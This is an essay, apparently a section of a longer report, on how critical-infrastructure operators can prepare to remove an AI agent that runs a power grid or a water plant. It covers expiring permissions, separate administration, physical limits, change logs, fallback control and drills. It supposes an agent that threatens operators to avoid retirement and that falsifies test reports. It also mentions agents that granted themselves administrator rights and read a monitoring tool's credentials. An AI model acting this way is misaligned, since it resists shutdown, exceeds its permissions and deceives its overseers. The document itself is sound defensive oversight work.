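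Bargaining with an agent could be a mistake even if both sides keep the deal. If 40 power companies use the same model, a threat that works at one may work at the rest, since the copies are likely to reason in similar ways. A concession that costs $1 million would then cost $40 million, and the next model may learn about the concession from published accounts. It would be safer for developers to decide in advance to store retired models, whether or not those models make threats, so that an agent gains nothing by making one.

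Talking to the agent may still be worthwhile if it produces information that staff can check, or gives them the three hours they need before demand rises in the morning. But the agent can use those hours too, and it works faster than they do. Responders should therefore keep preparing the removal while they talk, and carry it out when they are ready, whatever the agent has offered.

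## What to build before an AI agent is given control

In the dispatch example, the power company stopped trusting the agent and then had to trace the agent's accounts, bring back retired staff and review thousands of settings. Most of this work is easier and cheaper to do before handing over control, while the company can still decide not to. However, the preparations cost money, and some can themselves cause an outage.

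### Permissions that expire

Suppose an agent holds 400 passwords and keys, and an administrator needs three minutes to cancel each one. Cancelling them all would take 20 hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 7,200 actions in that time, some of which might create new accounts. Five administrators could finish in four hours, but only if they had a complete list of the passwords and keys.

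If an agent's permissions expire, staff can withdraw its authority without a complete list of them. A renewal service outside the agent's control issues signed permissions that are valid for 15 minutes. The equipment, or a gateway in front of it, checks the signature and the time before obeying a command. When staff tell the service to stop renewing, every permission lapses within 15 minutes, including any they have forgotten. An agent that acts every ten seconds could still take 90 actions in that time, so staff also need a switch that blocks the most dangerous commands at once.

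In May 2026 ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with CISA and four other agencies. The guidance recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and warns about systems that check a permission only at startup and then rely on the stored result. An expired permission would keep working in such a system, so the gateway has to check every command, even in an already open session. It also has to reject any account that the renewal service did not issue. Otherwise the agent could create an ordinary password that never expires. Many older controllers cannot check signatures, so each one must be reachable only through a gateway.

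When the permissions lapse, the equipment keeps following the agent's last instruction. Suppose that instruction left a pump running, and its tank is gaining 100 cubic metres an hour with room for 300 more. The tank will overflow after three hours. A local controller that starts the pump when the tank falls to 40% full and stops it at 80% would prevent this. Engineers have to choose a safe state for each piece of equipment that the agent cannot change. Some safe states do not last long. Power stations can hold their last output, but in the dispatch example the spare capacity would run out within half an hour on a winter morning.

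A breakdown of the renewal service can also cut the agent off when nobody wants to remove it. Suppose the service breaks down 12 times a year for an average of ten minutes, with short failures common and long ones rare (an exponential distribution). If the agent renews its 15-minute permissions every minute, about three breakdowns a year will last long enough to cut it off. With one-hour permissions, this would happen about once in 34 years, but withdrawing the agent's authority could take an hour. An operator might therefore use short permissions for commands that move equipment and longer ones for reading sensors. Running the service on several servers would make breakdowns rarer. An intruder could still take the service down, so something else must be ready to take over whenever the permissions lapse.

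### Systems the agent cannot administer

Expiring permissions are useless if the agent can make the renewal service keep extending them. OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators and read the credentials of a tool monitoring them. An operator therefore has to keep the agent out of the login directory, the renewal service, the backups, the clocks and the management network. The May guidance says agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that system designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval.

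Indirect routes are easy to overlook. The agent may have no account on the login server but still have permission to copy or restart the virtual machine the server runs on. Or it may be able to install updates on the administrators' laptops. Staff can look for these routes by listing everything the agent can change, then everything those systems can change, and so on. If any route reaches the renewal service, the separation has failed.

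Separate administration requires a second, smaller directory and dedicated computers, which staff have to patch themselves because the agent cannot. Staff can also lock themselves out. If only one engineer has the keys, that person has the same sole control that Terry Childs had in San Francisco, so at least two people need access, and a sealed copy of the keys needs to be kept in a safe.

### Physical limits

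Some limits do not depend on passwords at all. Cyber-Informed Engineering, an approach that the US Department of Energy sponsors, asks engineers to design equipment so that a compromised computer can do less harm. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three ways to do this with physical mechanisms:

- **Direct replacement** puts a physical mechanism in place of a digital one, such as a float valve that closes when a tank is full.
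- **Redundancy** combines the two, so that a pump runs only if both the controller and a float switch permit it.
- **Boundary mechanisms** act at a fixed threshold, as a pressure relief valve does.

Suppose an agent controls the disinfectant at a plant that treats 10 million litres of water a day. If the dosing pump can deliver at most 40 kilograms a day, the agent cannot raise the dose above 4 milligrams a litre. But if the flow falls by half, the same pump can deliver 8 milligrams a litre. The engineer has to size the pump for the lowest flow or add a switch that stops it when the flow drops. A small pump may be too weak after a flood contaminates the river, so the plant might keep a larger one that only a person on site can start.

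Lampe and Gold acknowledge that such controls are hard to scale, because engineers often design them for one specific situation. They also suggest using simpler equipment where the loss of performance is tolerable. For example, a motor drive set by small physical switches is harder to tamper with than one set by software, because an agent would have to persuade someone to go there and change the switches.

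Physical limits do not prevent harm within the permitted range, such as a power schedule that leaves too little in reserve.

### A record of every change

After removing an agent, engineers have to work out what it altered. If each change the agent makes passes through the gateway, the gateway can record the old value, new value, time and permission before forwarding it. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. If staff copy the latest hash to a separate computer each day, a rewritten record will no longer match the copy. The May guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person approve any request to delete logs.

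The agencies warn that full logs of agents' reasoning can be enormous and repetitive. A record of changes is much smaller. The 14,600 changes in the dispatch example would take up about 15 megabytes at one kilobyte each, so the company could keep the record permanently and discard the reasoning logs after a few months.

Reading the agent's changes takes the most time. At 20 changes a day and ten minutes each, this would take about 23 hours a week, more than half of one engineer's time. The company could check only programs, alarm limits and protection settings, but a harmful change elsewhere would then be more likely to go unnoticed. Reviewing changes soon after the agent makes them is still easier than starting two years later, when reversing one setting may break several others that depend on it.

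The record also has to show which changes the agent made. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA and ASD's ACSC in December 2025, advises giving an AI system an identity in the logs distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose lasting, verifiable identities for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. The agent can remain identifiable in the record long after its permissions expire. A lasting identity would not, however, reveal what the agent did with a stolen human password.

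### Who takes over

The December principles call for AI-run processes that can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also call for operators to set thresholds for switching away from AI and to plan how to bypass or replace it.

Simple automatic control can take over from the agent within seconds. A conventional dispatch program, for instance, follows fixed rules about cost and spare capacity. It will probably waste some fuel, and it may fail in conditions its rules do not cover, such as an ice storm that brings down several lines. If the program calculated schedules alongside the agent every day, without sending them, staff would see when its data had gone out of date.

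Trained people cope better with the unexpected, but they take longer to start and they get tired. A different AI model might keep more of the efficiency. It would need its own credentials and computers, and preferably a different developer, or one failure could disable both models.

A second copy of the same model works well as a spare if a server breaks, but it is a poor replacement for an agent that misbehaved, because whatever misled one copy will probably mislead the other. The May guidance suggests having redundant agents check each other's outputs, which also calls for different models.

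A large operator could rely on simple control for the first hour, people for the following weeks, and then a new model once engineers have tested it.

### Keeping staff in practice

The December principles warn that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Gruetzemacher counts this as a way to lose control without any hostile AI, since people may depend on a system for so long that they can no longer manage without it.

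Staff turnover alone could leave a company short of dispatchers fairly quickly. If it starts with 12, 15% leave each year and nobody replaces them, about five remain after five years. That is barely enough to staff one post around the clock, and none of the five has done the job since the agent took over.

Neither the May guidance nor the December principles specifies how often staff should practise taking over. If ten dispatchers each run one eight-hour shift by hand every month, out of about 90, the company gives up about 11% of the agent's fuel savings. If they each do it once a quarter, the company gives up less than 4%. A simulator costs less and lets staff rehearse disasters that nobody would create on a live grid, but it won't reveal that a real switch has jammed or that a neighbouring company has changed its phone number. Monthly simulator sessions and a live shift every quarter,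 with more practice if people make serious mistakes, seem a sensible start, though no study supports that exact schedule.

Lampe and Gold recommend regular manual drills with written procedures, and manual modes that need very few people. They also describe an exercise called "A Day Without Automation", in which engineers anticipate how the loss of people, materials or equipment would affect an automated plant.

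Many operators would struggle to run their systems manually for long. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure comes from a report by an industry group that wants more government support for OT security, and some of the other organisations may be able to keep up a reduced service. Still, 48 hours is far short of the three months that the Australian and Canadian agencies ask operators to plan for.

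### Restarting a grid under attack

The best public evidence from drills comes from RADICS, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It aimed to help engineers restore power within seven days of a cyber-attack too severe for power companies to recover from alone. DARPA held seven exercises, the last in October 2020.

The fourth took place in November 2018 on Plum Island, off Long Island, with more than 100 participants, real substations and live 13,200-volt lines. In the scenario, the power had been off for a month and the backup batteries were flat. Operators from real utilities, working as two fictional companies, had to perform a black start, which means restarting a grid without outside power. A small diesel generator energises one substation, which helps energise the next, until there is enough power to start large plants. The operators also had to keep one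 old building supplied, with inflatable dancing figures on its roof to show when it had power.

Meanwhile, a team of hackers attacked the recovery. One attack wiped data and forced participants to rebuild a substantial part of the network's settings, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. Some of the 40 or 50 circuit breakers were compromised.

*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes a test in which participants first restored power by hand. One company assumed it could not trust its computers and sent workers to flip the switches. A hacking attack later knocked out that company's supply, but operators had restored power to the building by the end of the seventh day.

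That result is weak evidence of how a real recovery would go. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) explains that the hackers made the attacks harder whenever the defenders were doing well, so the operators were almost certain to succeed narrowly. DARPA mainly wanted to find out where its experimental tools broke down.

Some of those problems would also matter when removing an AI agent. Researchers spent a day investigating an apparent attack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect live equipment. Operators often needed the tools' inventors to come and adjust them, a trip that took an hour or two by ferry but might take days in a national blackout.

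Other methods look more promising. Some of the tools measured physical effects instead of relying on the grid's digital signals, so compromised computers could not falsify their readings. Most breakers also stop accepting remote commands when a technician switches them to "local", according to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020). That would take control away from an agent without anyone having to find its passwords, but it is slow on a large grid. Twenty crews, each visiting one substation an hour, would need 25 hours to cover a region with 500 substations.

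DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports that by the seventh exercise, utility staff and the National Guard were running the tools themselves. This was progress, because a tool that only its inventor can use is little help in an emergency. DARPA gives no restoration times for that exercise, and says that grid devices still lacked built-in support for forensic investigation. If operators lost their main control software, they could spend weeks modelling the grid by hand. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University cut the modelling from days to minutes or less on an ordinary laptop.

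RADICS did not test a case where the adversary being removed was the grid's usual operator. Its volunteers were current power company employees. A company whose dispatchers left two years ago would start from a worse position, even with the same tools.

### Measuring readiness

An operator can test its own preparations and set conditions the agent's deployment has to meet. The thresholds here are suggestions, not an official standard.

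| Measure | How to test it | Sign that the operator is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw authority | Stop the renewals and note the last command that any equipment obeys | Commands still work after the permissions should have lapsed |
| Handover time | Time the replacement from the alarm to its first correct instruction | It takes longer than local equipment can hold a safe state |
| Hours of service without the agent | Run on the replacement during high demand | The service would fail before engineers could rebuild or replace the agent |
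| Staff in practice | Count the people who have run the system by hand in the past quarter | There are fewer than five for each round-the-clock post |
| Hidden access | Plant harmless test accounts and ask staff to find them | Staff miss one that could operate equipment |
| Understanding of changes | Pick entries from the record at random and ask an engineer to explain them | Nobody can explain a change to a vital system |

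The measures depend on one another. If the grid can hold for 30 minutes but the on-call dispatcher needs 45 minutes to reach the control room, the company is not ready. Similarly, 48 hours of manual operation is not enough if rebuilding the agent would take three weeks.

A good drill record can be misleading. If a quarter of all handovers failed, an operator would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten drills in a row. Staff may also prepare for a drill they know is coming, so some drills should be unannounced and held at an hour when a failed handover would do little harm.

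### How the official documents compare

The May guidance is strongest on the agent's authority, covering identities, expiring credentials, logs and ways to return an agent to an earlier version. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a company that followed it would not have put an agent in charge of dispatch. Its recommendation that uncertain agents stop and refer the matter to a person is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but dangerous for one that is balancing a grid, unless the replacement takes over immediately.

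For equipment that has to keep running, the December principles are more useful. Under them, operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, and large language models, the kind behind most AI agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The principles also cover AI that arrives inside a supplier's product. Operators should ask whether it works without a constant internet connection, and put in the contract when they can switch the AI features off. But the principles set no maximum handover time and no minimum hours of service without AI.

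Cyber-Informed Engineering starts from the damage to be prevented, whatever its cause, so a relief valve designed with human hackers in mind works equally well against an AI agent. Applying it takes more judgement than following a step-by-step procedure, because Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives engineering teams questions to answer. A small utility may have nobody with time to answer them.

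An operator could reasonably begin with the physical limits, then build the fallback that the December principles describe, and use the May guidance to control what the agent is allowed to do. The May guidance also recommends extending an agent's access in stages, and the operator could make passing the readiness tests a condition of each extension.

### The cost in lost automation

The obvious objection is that these measures give up much of the benefit of automation. If people must stay in practice, approve important actions and review changes, the operator pays for both the agent and the staff it was meant to replace.

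The cost objection is fairly weak for the power company. The agent saves about $290 million a year in fuel. Employing ten dispatchers at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, and having each of them work one live shift per quarter would add about $11 million in fuel. The total is less than 5% of the savings, although it excludes gateways, separate networks and engineers' time.

The cost objection is much stronger for a small water utility that wants an agent so that nobody has to work at night. The savings are mostly wages, and keeping five trained operators would cancel those savings. Such a utility would probably do better with a float switch and a simple controller, using the agent only for advice. Under the December principles, operators should likewise consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before choosing AI.

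Human approval is the hardest precaution to apply to an agent that is useful because it is fast. A person cannot check every adjustment if the agent makes one every few seconds. Physical limits and a conventional program can screen the routine adjustments, so that people only have to approve the rare actions that are hard to reverse.

Preparation also affects whether anybody will order the removal. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. The same is true inside a company. A manager who expects a blackout will want more proof than one falsified test report, and the agent will keep its access while staff look for that proof. If the manager knows that the grid can run for a month without the agent, they can remove it after that one report.
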